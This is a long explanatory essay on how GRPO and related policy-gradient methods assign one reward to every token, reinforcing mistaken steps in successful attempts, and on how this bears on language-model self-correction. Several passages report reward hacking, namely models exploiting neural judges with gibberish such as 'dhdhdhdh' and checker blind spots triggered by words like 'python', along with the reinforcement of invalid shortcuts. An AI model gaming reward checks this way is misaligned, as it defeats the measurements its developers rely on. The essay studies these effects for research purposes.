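# How policy-gradient training can reinforce wrong reasoning steps, and what this does to self-correction in language models

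## How whole-trajectory training works and what self-correction means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers use it to make large language models better at mathematics, programming and using tools. Usually, a program checks the final answer, and the training software applies that single score to everything the model wrote to reach it, including mistakes it later corrected. Such training may therefore teach the mistakes along with the solution. Whether this is a problem depends on the details of the update and on which ability we mean, because a model can become more accurate without getting better at noticing or fixing its own errors.

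### From a prompt to a score

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats on the longer text. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the text that follows, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

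$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probabilities for the next token. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*).

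A trajectory is everything the model writes in one attempt at a task, plus any tool outputs it receives. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop for a mathematics model that can run Python. The model writes some reasoning, then a block of code, and stops. Software extracts the code, runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues. The result may be the program's output, an error message with its traceback, or a notice that the program timed out. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

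The trajectory then receives a reward, $R(y)$. In *rStar2-Agent*, the model must put its final answer inside a marked box, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. For a programming task, the check might be a set of unit tests. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, not on the rest of the trajectory. Training on rewards that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

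### From a score to a change in probabilities

The aim of training is to raise the average reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)]$, where the average runs over trajectories that the model itself produces. Ordinary neural network training would follow the slope of the score with respect to the weights, but a unit test has no such slope. It passes or fails. Policy-gradient methods get around this by differentiating the probability of the trajectory instead. The identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ turns the slope of the average reward into something that sampling can estimate:

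$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(y) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction in which to move the weights to increase the expression that follows it. REINFORCE samples a trajectory and finds, for each token, the direction that would make it more probable in its context. It then multiplies every direction by the trajectory's single reward, adds the results, and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the sum.

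Tool outputs add nothing to the sum. An error message comes from the Python interpreter, and its probability given the code does not depend on $\theta$, so its term in the derivative is zero. Training software has to enforce this with a mask, a list of ones for tokens the model wrote and zeros for tokens a tool inserted. The error message stays in the context, so the model can still react to it. *ReToolSQL* (2026) explains that, without the mask, training would push a model that queries a database to predict the rows the database returns, which amounts to memorising its contents.

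With rewards of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE pushes up every token of a success and does nothing at all with a failure. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, some estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one and a constant push on all of them cancels, but it makes the estimate less noisy. What remains is the advantage. A positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and a zero leaves it alone. (That last part is only approximately true in practice, since all contexts share the same weights and an update aimed at one of them can disturb another.)

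In theory, each token should get its own advantage, defined as the expected reward after choosing that token minus the expected reward just before. When the reward is 0 or 1, the expected reward before the token is the prefix value, the probability that the model succeeds if it continues from that point. A wrong step lowers the prefix value, so it should get a negative advantage even when the attempt later recovers. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network called a critic to estimate these values. But the critic must be about as large as the model itself, and Shen and colleagues note that it becomes unstable when rewards are sparse or binary, as they are here.

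### GRPO, and one number for every token

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ trajectories, and the trainer compares their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j - \mu)^2}$$

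$A_i$ is the advantage of trajectory $i$, $\mu$ the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The trainer then adjusts the weights to increase this objective, written here with tool outputs left out:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t \in M_i} \min\big(w_{i,t} A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

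$M_i$ is the set of positions in trajectory $i$ that the model wrote, and $n_i$ is the number of those positions. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the trajectory. It starts at 1 and changes as the trainer takes several steps on the same batch. The clip function returns the ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and otherwise returns the nearest limit. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has grown by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, the objective stops pushing it up. Similarly, it stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. KL is a standard measure of the difference between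 two probability distributions, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Neither clipping nor the KL penalty depends on whether a step was correct. Clipping responds to how far a probability has already moved. The original *DeepSeekMath* run made one update per batch, so the ratio of new to old probabilities was 1 and clipping had no effect. Shang and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 to encourage exploration.

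For wrong steps, the most important feature of $A_i$ is that it has an index for the trajectory but none for the token. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward only at the end, GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. GRPO compares whole attempts with each other, not parts of the same attempt. This also holds for trajectories with many turns. *PBSD* (2026) writes out the gradient for a search agent, and the same $A_i$ multiplies every token of every turn. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes this as the default in most language model training.

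### Eight attempts at one coding task

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and four pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each success gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$.

In one of the four successes, the model wrote and ran the same buggy program three times and got the same error message each time. On the fourth run it fixed the bug, and the tests passed. Every token the model wrote in this trajectory receives +1, including all three copies of the faulty program, while the error messages receive nothing.

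Suppose the model wrote 1,200 tokens in the trajectory, including three faulty copies of the code at 200 tokens each. Half of the trajectory's total weight in the update then goes to code that did not work. Dividing by $n_i$ does reduce the weight on each token. A clean success of 400 tokens has the same total weight, so each of its tokens gets three times as much. But faulty code still gets half of the longer trajectory's weight.

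A single update raises the probability of each submitted program given the context before it. Reinforcing the first copy makes the model more likely to write the buggy program when given the task. Reinforcing the second and third copies makes it more likely to resubmit a program right after an error message about that program, which is a different and arguably worse habit. Reinforcing the fixed version makes it more likely to repair the bug after three failures.

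Training also penalises sound work in the four failed attempts. If one of them began with a correct program that a later edit spoiled, the correct program gets −1. *TACO* (2026), which proposes a remedy for tool-using models, describes both errors. Training reinforces a tool call whenever the attempt ends well, whether or not the call helped, and penalises a correct early answer if a later call ruins it.

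A successful trajectory is reinforced more strongly when the task is harder for the model. If the trajectory with the faulty code had been the only success among the eight, its advantage would have been about +2.65, against −0.38 for each failure. With seven successes, its advantage would have been only +0.38, against −2.65 for the one failure. So faulty code in a lucky success is reinforced most on problems the model rarely solves. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

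### Karpathy's complaint

The best-known objection to this scheme comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy imagined a model making a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. Training then goes to those three and, in Karpathy's words, "every single thing you did along the way, every single token gets upweighted". That includes any wrong alleys the model went down first. Karpathy called this terrible, and compared it to sucking supervision through a straw, since a long piece of work yields one number that the trainer then spreads over the whole of it. (Karpathy also said that the methods that came before were much worse.)

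This correctly describes how GRPO assigns credit. It fits PPO less well, because a good critic can give a wrong step a negative advantage inside a successful attempt. Karpathy's further claim, that the result is noise, is harder to assess. Statistical noise averages out over enough samples, so it only adds to the time and computing power needed, whereas a systematic push towards wrong steps would not average out. The faulty program that got +1 above may well have got −1 in some of the failed attempts, so assessing the claim requires knowing whether the updates reinforce or discourage such steps overall.

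Noise alone can make training inefficient, though. In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) shows that with a single final reward, the variance of the summed update grows in the worst case with the square of the trajectory's length, because it contains one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens. Treating each token as a separate action, rather than the whole answer as one action, doesn't change this, because the two formulas are identical when the only reward comes at the end.

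Developers accept these problems mainly because outcome rewards are easy to compute and hard to cheat. Comparing an answer with a known solution, or running some tests, takes no human labour. Scoring the steps is much harder because, as Jang notes, a property like "the tests pass" applies to the finished answer and has no obvious value halfway through. Developers usually have another neural network score the steps, but models learn to exploit such judges during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports seeing this in large training runs and therefore avoiding neural reward models for reasoning tasks, for both outcomes and steps. Karpathy described a run in which rewards suddenly became perfect because the solutions trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judging model scored at 100%.

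### Being right, noticing, and revising

The model that ran the same broken program three times failed in more than one way, and papers on "self-correction" do not always distinguish these failures. First-attempt accuracy is how often the model is right before any revision. Detection is recognising that something it has already written is wrong. Revision is replacing it with something better. Here, self-correction means detection followed by successful revision.

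First-attempt accuracy needs a first attempt that one can point to. In a long stretch of reasoning full of second thoughts there may be none. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, get around this in a system that answers questions about videos by making the model commit to an answer, look at more of the video, and then confirm or change what it said. Three numbers then describe its behaviour: the first-attempt accuracy $a$, the repair rate $\rho$ (the share of wrong first answers that revision fixes) and the break rate $\delta$ (the share of correct first answers that it spoils). If the model always goes through the revision stage,

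$$\text{final accuracy} = (1-\delta)\,a + \rho\,(1-a)$$

The break rate is easy to overlook, but a high one can cancel the gains from repairing wrong answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their own answers with no outside help. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 35% right at first. Revision repaired about a fifth of its wrong answers but broke 38% of its correct ones, leaving accuracy at 34.5%. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, the same model repaired about 74% of its errors, broke no correct answers, and improved from 76% to 94%.

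A model can also be much better at detecting its errors than at fixing them, or the reverse. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong answers to school mathematics problems from three older models and tested the two abilities separately. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 27% when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%. A model can fix more errors than it recognises because it can solve a problem again and reach the right answer without identifying the original error. The detection figures should be read with some caution because Li ran that test only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

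Whether self-correction works also depends heavily on where the feedback comes from. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field up to May 2024 and divided the process into a first response, feedback on it, and a refinement. Revision worked well with reliable outside feedback, such as from a code interpreter. When a prompted model had to supply the feedback itself, they found no convincing success except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. They concluded that the bottleneck was feedback, specifically detecting the mistake. The newer models that Stav and colleagues tested do better than the survey suggests, with pooled gains on every benchmark, though the largest and most reliable gains came on tasks where checking is easy.

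When an agent repairs its code after a traceback, it shows that it can revise its work. This is little evidence that it can detect errors, because the interpreter detected this one. Interpreters also catch only some kinds of mistake. If the program runs without an error message but prints the wrong number, the model has to find the problem unaided.

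## What the update does to a wrong step

Some attempts reinforce the faulty program in the coding example, and others may penalise it. To assess Karpathy's complaint, we need to know whether the updates reinforce or penalise the program on average, and how many attempts it takes to see this average effect.

### The average push on one choice

Take a point partway through a trajectory where the model could do several things, such as resubmitting a program or editing it. (Each of these consists of many tokens, but treating it as a single action keeps the algebra short.) The model gives each action $a$ a raw score $z_a$, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

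$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Let $Q(a)$ be the prefix value just after action $a$, and let $V = \sum_b \pi(b)\,Q(b)$ be the average prefix value at this point. Suppose the model takes action $b$ and the trajectory ends with reward $R$. If the baseline is $c$, the policy-gradient rule changes the logit of action $a$ in proportion to

$$(R - c)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi(a)\big)$$

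where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ is the action the model took and 0 otherwise. A reward above the baseline raises the logit of the chosen action and lowers all the others. After action $b$ the average reward is $Q(b)$, so averaging over everything the model might do gives

$$\sum_b \pi(b)\,(Q(b)-c)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)\big) = \pi(a)(Q(a)-c) - \pi(a)(V-c) = \pi(a)\,\big(Q(a)-V\big)$$

The baseline cancels out of the average update, leaving the action's probability times the gap between its prefix value and the average prefix value at that point. If a step leaves the model less likely to succeed than average at that point, the average update makes the step less likely, even though some trajectories that contain it succeed and make it more likely. The average update is small if the gap is small, for example because the model nearly always repairs the mistake later.

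The formula has no term for whether a step is valid. An invalid inference that usually leads to the right answer has a high prefix value, so training will reinforce it on average, not just in unlucky batches. Averaging therefore protects the model from a wrong step only if that step lowers its chance of success.

### A bug the model repeats nine times in ten

Suppose a program has just failed its tests. The model resubmits it unchanged with probability 0.9 and fixes the bug with probability 0.1. Its chance of eventually passing is 0.5 after an unchanged resubmission, because it may still fix the bug later, and 0.9 after a fix. The average prefix value here is therefore $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. The baseline is 0.3, the success rate over all attempts at the task, many of which went wrong elsewhere.

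When the model repeats the bug, its reward beats the baseline by 0.2 on average. The factor $1 - \pi(a)$ is 0.1, so the logit for repeating rises by 0.02 (in units of the learning rate). When the model fixes the bug, its reward beats the baseline by 0.6, and the factor for the repeat logit is −0.9, so that logit falls by 0.54. The mean is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 - 0.1 \times 0.54 = -0.036$$

which matches the formula, $0.9 \times (0.5 - 0.54)$. Nine times in ten the model repeats the bug and, on average, the update makes it slightly more likely to do so again. One time in ten it fixes the bug, and a much larger update pushes the other way. Karpathy's description is right about the typical trajectory and wrong about the total.

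The net effect takes many visits to show, however. Eight independent visits to this point contain no fix with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%, and in that case the repeat logit rises by 0.16 on average. The logit can still fall without a fix if fewer than three of the eight attempts succeed. The update can also make fixing less likely, if an attempt fixes the bug but then fails for some other reason. Allowing for both, about 41% of batches of eight visits push the model towards repeating the bug. A single visit's push has a standard deviation of about 0.19, more than five times the size of its mean, so it takes about 117 visits before the mean is two standard errors below zero.

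A better baseline helps with this. If the trainer subtracted 0.54, the prefix value at this point, a repeat would lower its own logit by 0.004 on average instead of raising it. The mean would still be −0.036, but the variance would halve and 58 visits would be enough. PPO trains a critic to estimate this prefix value. GRPO has only one baseline for the whole prompt, so it compares a repeat with attempts that may have had nothing to do with this bug.

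Bad luck in early updates can also slow the later correction. If those updates raise the probability of repeating from 0.9 to 0.99, the mean push shrinks from −0.036 to −0.004, because the model now rarely produces the fix and so has few chances to learn that repeating is worse.

This analysis assumes that the model repeatedly returns to the same point. Real trajectories rarely reproduce a failed program and its error message exactly, so the averaging has to happen across similar situations, through the weights they share. How well learning transfers from one bug to another has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the algebra.

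### How much noise the group removes

The baseline drops out of the average update exactly only if it doesn't depend on the trajectory being scored, but GRPO's group mean includes that trajectory's own reward. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) states as a proposition that averaging only the other trajectories' rewards leaves the estimate unbiased, while including the trajectory's own reward multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. In a group of eight, this makes the average update one eighth smaller in every direction, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate.

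Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, rewrite the update, before any scaling by the standard deviation, as an average over pairs of trajectories. Each pair contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)\big)\,(R_i - R_j)$$

A pair of attempts with equal rewards contributes nothing to the update. When one attempt succeeds and the other fails, the update pushes the model towards the success and away from the failure. If both attempts contain the same wrong step after exactly the same text, the two gradients for that step cancel, so the pair provides no training signal for it.

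Their main theorem is that the squared error of GRPO's gradient falls as $1/G$, and that for large groups it matches an "oracle" that uses the true success rate on each prompt. This is a good result for GRPO, but the oracle's baseline is also a single number per prompt. Neither method uses the prefix value of 0.54 after the failed run, so both would need the 117 visits rather than the 58.

Reducing noise in the gradient may not speed up learning. Sakib trained a two-billion-parameter model to use tools in a simulated back office where each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. In one version, all attempts in a group faced the same schedule of faults, so they differed only in what the model did. Sharing the schedule cut the variance of the gradient by 40% to 63% at the checkpoints Sakib measured. Final success rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three pairs of runs,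 but the learning curves did not meet the criterion Sakib had registered in advance.

### Sound and flawed reasoning as a whole

The derivation so far follows one step at one point, whereas *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts whole trajectories by whether all their reasoning is accurate and complete. Let $p_c$ be the share of trajectories with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for flawed reasoning. The theorem is that, on average, GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one.

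It needs two assumptions. The first, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence, is that $\alpha > \beta$. They expect this to hold because pre-training on huge amounts of text gives a model strong logical habits. The second is that the group contains both successes and failures and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to settle at their expected values.

The proof is short. The average reward over all trajectories is

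$$\mu = p_c\,\alpha + (1-p_c)\,\beta$$

In a large group every trajectory's reward has $\mu$ subtracted from it, and the result is divided by the same $\sigma$. The average advantage of sound reasoning is therefore $(\alpha - \mu)/\sigma$ and that of flawed reasoning is $(\beta - \mu)/\sigma$. Substituting for $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{p_c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

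Since $\alpha > \beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises throughout training.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's trajectories contain sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gets the right answer 80% of the time and flawed reasoning 50% of the time. Then $\mu = 0.62$ and, because rewards are 0 or 1, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38} \approx 0.49$. The average advantages are about +0.37 for sound reasoning and −0.25 for flawed reasoning, but each individual success gets +0.78 and each failure gets −1.28, whatever the reasoning was like. Training therefore reinforces the half of the flawed trajectories that succeed, and these make up 48% of all the trajectories it reinforces. The average advantage for flawed reasoning is negative only because the other half fail and receive a larger penalty.

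How fast would the flawed share fall? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, have worked this out for a closely related problem, a checker that sometimes accepts bad solutions and rejects good ones. The two problems match if we treat the answer check as an unreliable test of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, make the same point: if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer that a model reached through flawed steps is a false positive. For a model that chooses between good and bad solutions through a softmax, the bad share $p$ changes as

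$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $J$ is the checker's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. In Wen and colleagues' terms $J = \alpha - \beta$, which is 0.3 in the example. If $J$ is positive, the bad share shrinks towards zero. If $J$ is zero it drifts at random, and if $J$ is negative it grows until bad solutions take over. A smaller positive $J$ means slower learning but the same destination, hence the title. Slower can mean a lot slower, though. When good solutions sometimes fail the check, the bad share eventually falls only in proportion to $1/t$, against $1/t^2$ with a perfect checker.

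Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and corrupting the rewards at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. But the final scores differed when the training budget was limited. Gupta and Joshi report that at $J = 0.3$ the model reached 16.0 when the noise mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 when it mostly accepted wrong ones, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

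*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks at errors that arise naturally, from unit tests that let some incorrect programs through. In training runs on three families of models, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any family, which fits a positive $J$. The theory also predicts that these programs eventually disappear, but their share fell in only one family. In the other two it stayed flat, and it was still flat in a run twice as long.

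### Where the result breaks down

This result depends mainly on Wen and colleagues' first assumption. If flawed reasoning succeeds as often as sound reasoning, then $\alpha - \beta = 0$, both average advantages are zero, and training favours neither. If flawed reasoning succeeds more often, training favours it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that biases from pre-training may lead to right answers through spurious correlations, and that GRPO could then reinforce those biases.

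Even when $\alpha$ is comfortably above $\beta$, training can reinforce some kinds of flawed reasoning, because the theorem describes flawed reasoning only on average. In the example above, 60% of trajectories were flawed and half of those succeeded. Suppose that a sixth of the flawed trajectories (10% of all trajectories) use an invalid shortcut that gets the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 42% of the time. The overall success rate for flawed reasoning is still 50%, and its average advantage is still −0.25. But the shortcut's average advantage is $(0.9 - 0.62)/0.49$, or about +0.58, which is higher than that of sound reasoning, so training would strongly encourage the shortcut while discouraging flawed reasoning in general.

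In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues gave an arithmetic checker deliberate blind spots, so that certain features of a response could earn a reward for a wrong answer. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A blind spot that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it added too little reward. The harm tracked the extra reward from using the feature multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, much like the expected push $\pi(a)(Q(a)-V)$.

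Small groups are less of a problem for the theorem than its second assumption suggests. With two possible rewards, the average gradient of a successful trajectory's log-probability is $\nabla p/p$, where $p$ is the success rate on the prompt, and that of a failed one is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Raising the probability of successes and lowering that of failures therefore move the weights in the same direction on average, however many of each the group contains. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* that, without clipping, the expected GRPO update on one prompt is a positive multiple of the true gradient for any group size. A lemma in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that raising a trajectory's reward never lowers its advantage if the other rewards in the group stay fixed. Of Wen and colleagues' two classes, the one that succeeds more often therefore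 gets the higher average advantage, even in small groups.

Small groups distort the size of individual advantages. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look only at groups with both correct and wrong answers, since the others provide no training signal. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, a correct answer should get an advantage of 0.90 before any scaling, and a wrong answer −0.10. In groups of eight, they get about 0.79 and −0.17 on average. Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. So on hard problems GRPO gives too little credit to the rare trajectory that found a solution, although the direction of the average update remains correct. The larger problem with small groups, as in the two-action example, is that the update from any given batch may point the wrong way.

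The model also cannot learn a fix that never appears in any group. If it fixes the bug once in a thousand visits, eight visits miss the fix 99.2% of the time, and a thousand visits still miss it 37% of the time. The expected push away from repeating the bug is only −0.0004. If the probability of the fix is exactly zero, there is no push at all, and Rad and colleagues describe this as a barrier that reinforcement learning of this kind cannot cross by itself. By the same formula, when the model almost always repeats the bug, the factor $1 - \pi(a)$ is close to zero, so each repeat raises its own logit very little and the bug persists but hardly gets worse.

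### Clipping, length and scaling

The derivation used a plain policy gradient. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) writes out GRPO's full gradient, in which clipping determines whether a token contributes to the update.

After the first update from a batch, clipping can affect the bug and the fix differently. Suppose a single token decides between them and the limit is the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The fix starts at a probability of 0.1, so the objective stops pushing it up once it reaches 0.12. Repeating the bug starts at 0.9 and would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping can therefore limit the reinforcement of a rare fix but never that of a common bug, which is a good reason to raise the upper limit. The lower limit applies to both. But removing clipping altogether seems unwise when rewards are noisy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, random reward errors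 lowered scores by up to 30.7 points in training without clipping, and a short run that restored it recovered about 6 points.

Dividing by length is more troublesome for the theory, because the baseline no longer drops out. A trajectory that repeats a bug tends to be longer, so each of its tokens gets less weight. Suppose repeating makes trajectories twice as long. In the two-action example, this halves the average upward push from a repeat from 0.02 to 0.01, and the mean improves from −0.036 to −0.045. If the same choice occurs in an easy task with a baseline of 0.95, both actions do worse than the baseline, so a repeat mostly earns a penalty, and the extra length dilutes it. The mean weakens from −0.036 to −0.016. If repeating made trajectories more than nine times as long, the mean would turn positive, and the model would learn to repeat the bug because the extra length reduces the penalty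 per token. Length normalisation therefore strengthens the push against repeated mistakes on hard tasks and weakens it on easy ones. Some variants of GRPO leave it out.

Scaling by the standard deviation multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it cannot change which trajectories the update makes more likely and which it makes less likely. Wang and colleagues prove that with two reward values, scaling also preserves the average update direction on a single prompt at any group size. *SocialRL* (2026) finds the same for conversations with a reward at each turn, apart from an error that shrinks as $1/G$.

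Scaling matters more across prompts, because it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy ones. Wang and colleagues show that the multiplier grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0 or 1, which holds if we count only groups with mixed results. If all-wrong groups stay in the average as zeros, the multiplier levels off at $\sqrt{G-1}$, about 2.65 for groups of eight. The danger is therefore greatest in training schemes that discard all-wrong groups and sample replacements.

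This reweighting can make GRPO reinforce a habit it would otherwise discourage, when that habit affects many prompts. Suppose a weight update makes the model more inclined to resubmit failed programs. Success rises by 1 percentage point on prompts the model solves 2% of the time, where the failures are often random, and falls by 2 points on equally many prompts that it solves half the time. Overall accuracy falls, but GRPO divides each effect by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in large groups is about 0.14 for the first set of prompts and 0.5 for the second. The scaled effects are about +7 and −4, so GRPO favours the change.

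### What happens when attempts share an opening

GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, but several trajectories in a group may begin with the same text. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that the update then acts as if it scored the shared text separately. A process reward model is normally a trained network that scores individual reasoning steps, but here the score comes from the group of trajectories.

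Their proof assumes one update per batch, so that clipping plays no part, and a common variant of GRPO that averages over all tokens in the group without first dividing by each trajectory's length. Take a set $\lambda$ of trajectories that are identical up to some token. At each shared position they have the same token after the same text, and therefore the same gradient. Adding up that gradient times each trajectory's advantage gives the same result as multiplying it by the number of trajectories, $|\lambda|$, and by their average advantage:

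$$\hat{A}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{mean reward in } \lambda - \text{mean reward in the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Doing this for every shared stretch of text turns the GRPO objective into one that scores each step by the average advantage of the attempts that contain it. Suppose three of the eight coding attempts in the earlier group opened with the same buggy program, and only one of the three succeeded. Their advantages are +1, −1 and −1, so the program's effective advantage is −1/3.

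Sullivan and Koller found such overlap in almost every group when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. With six attempts per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings, and with 36 per group, none did. The overlap also grew during training as the model's attempts became more alike. But a single shared token is enough to count, and attempts at the same problem often start with the same few words. Once an attempt diverges from all the others, its remaining tokens are credited only for its own outcome, and a wrong step two thousand tokens into a solution will usually come after that point. The proof also restates the existing GRPO update without adding information to it, so the noise in the two-action example remains.

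Sullivan and Koller regard the factor $|\lambda|$ as a defect. When a shared opening has a positive score, the update reinforces it once for every trajectory that contains it, which can crowd out alternatives the model has barely explored. A negative score can make a good trajectory less likely because of the opening it shares with worse ones. In their example, six trajectories have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The third trajectory is the best in the group, but the mean reward for its opening is 0.33, against 0.42 for the whole group. The opening's advantage is therefore −0.22, and the update applies it three times.

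Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of trajectories that share it up to that point, so that every distinct step counts once. In the two-action example, this weakens the update when every attempt repeats the bug and strengthens it when one attempt finds the fix. Suppose eight attempts reach the failed run through identical text. If all eight resubmit the program word for word, ordinary GRPO raises the repeat logit by 0.16 on average, and λ-GRPO raises it by only 0.02. If seven repeat the bug and one fixes it, the total change in the repeat logit is −0.40 under GRPO and −0.52 under λ-GRPO.

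However, removing $|\lambda|$ means that the update no longer estimates the gradient of average reward, and the baseline no longer cancels. The factor $|\lambda|$ is the finite-sample form of $\pi(a)$, which appeared in the derivation of the expected push because the model takes common actions more often. λ-GRPO is therefore probably better seen as a deliberate choice to give rare steps more weight than as the repair of a mistake in GRPO.

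Sullivan and Koller compared λ-GRPO with ordinary GRPO by training two small models, with and without a KL penalty, and testing them on five mathematics benchmarks. λ-GRPO scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and reached its best validation accuracy in fewer than half as many steps on average. The largest gain was for the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the KL penalty, which averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with ordinary GRPO. However, that model had scored 51.8% before this training, so part of the gain came from avoiding harm done by ordinary GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages differed by less than two points, and ordinary GRPO was ahead in one of the two settings. λ-GRPO also doesn't change the sign of a shared opening's score. In their example, the opening of the best trajectory still gets −0.22,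 although that score is now applied only once.

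## Why a mistake that gets repaired costs little

Even with unlimited samples and no noise, training discourages a mistake only weakly on average if the model usually repairs it. Lin and colleagues worked out how weak this effect is for a model that gives a first answer and then gets a chance to revise it.

### What a correct first answer is worth

The earlier formula for final accuracy combined first-attempt accuracy $a$, repair rate $\rho$ and break rate $\delta$. Collecting the terms in $a$ gives

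$$\text{final accuracy} = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a$$

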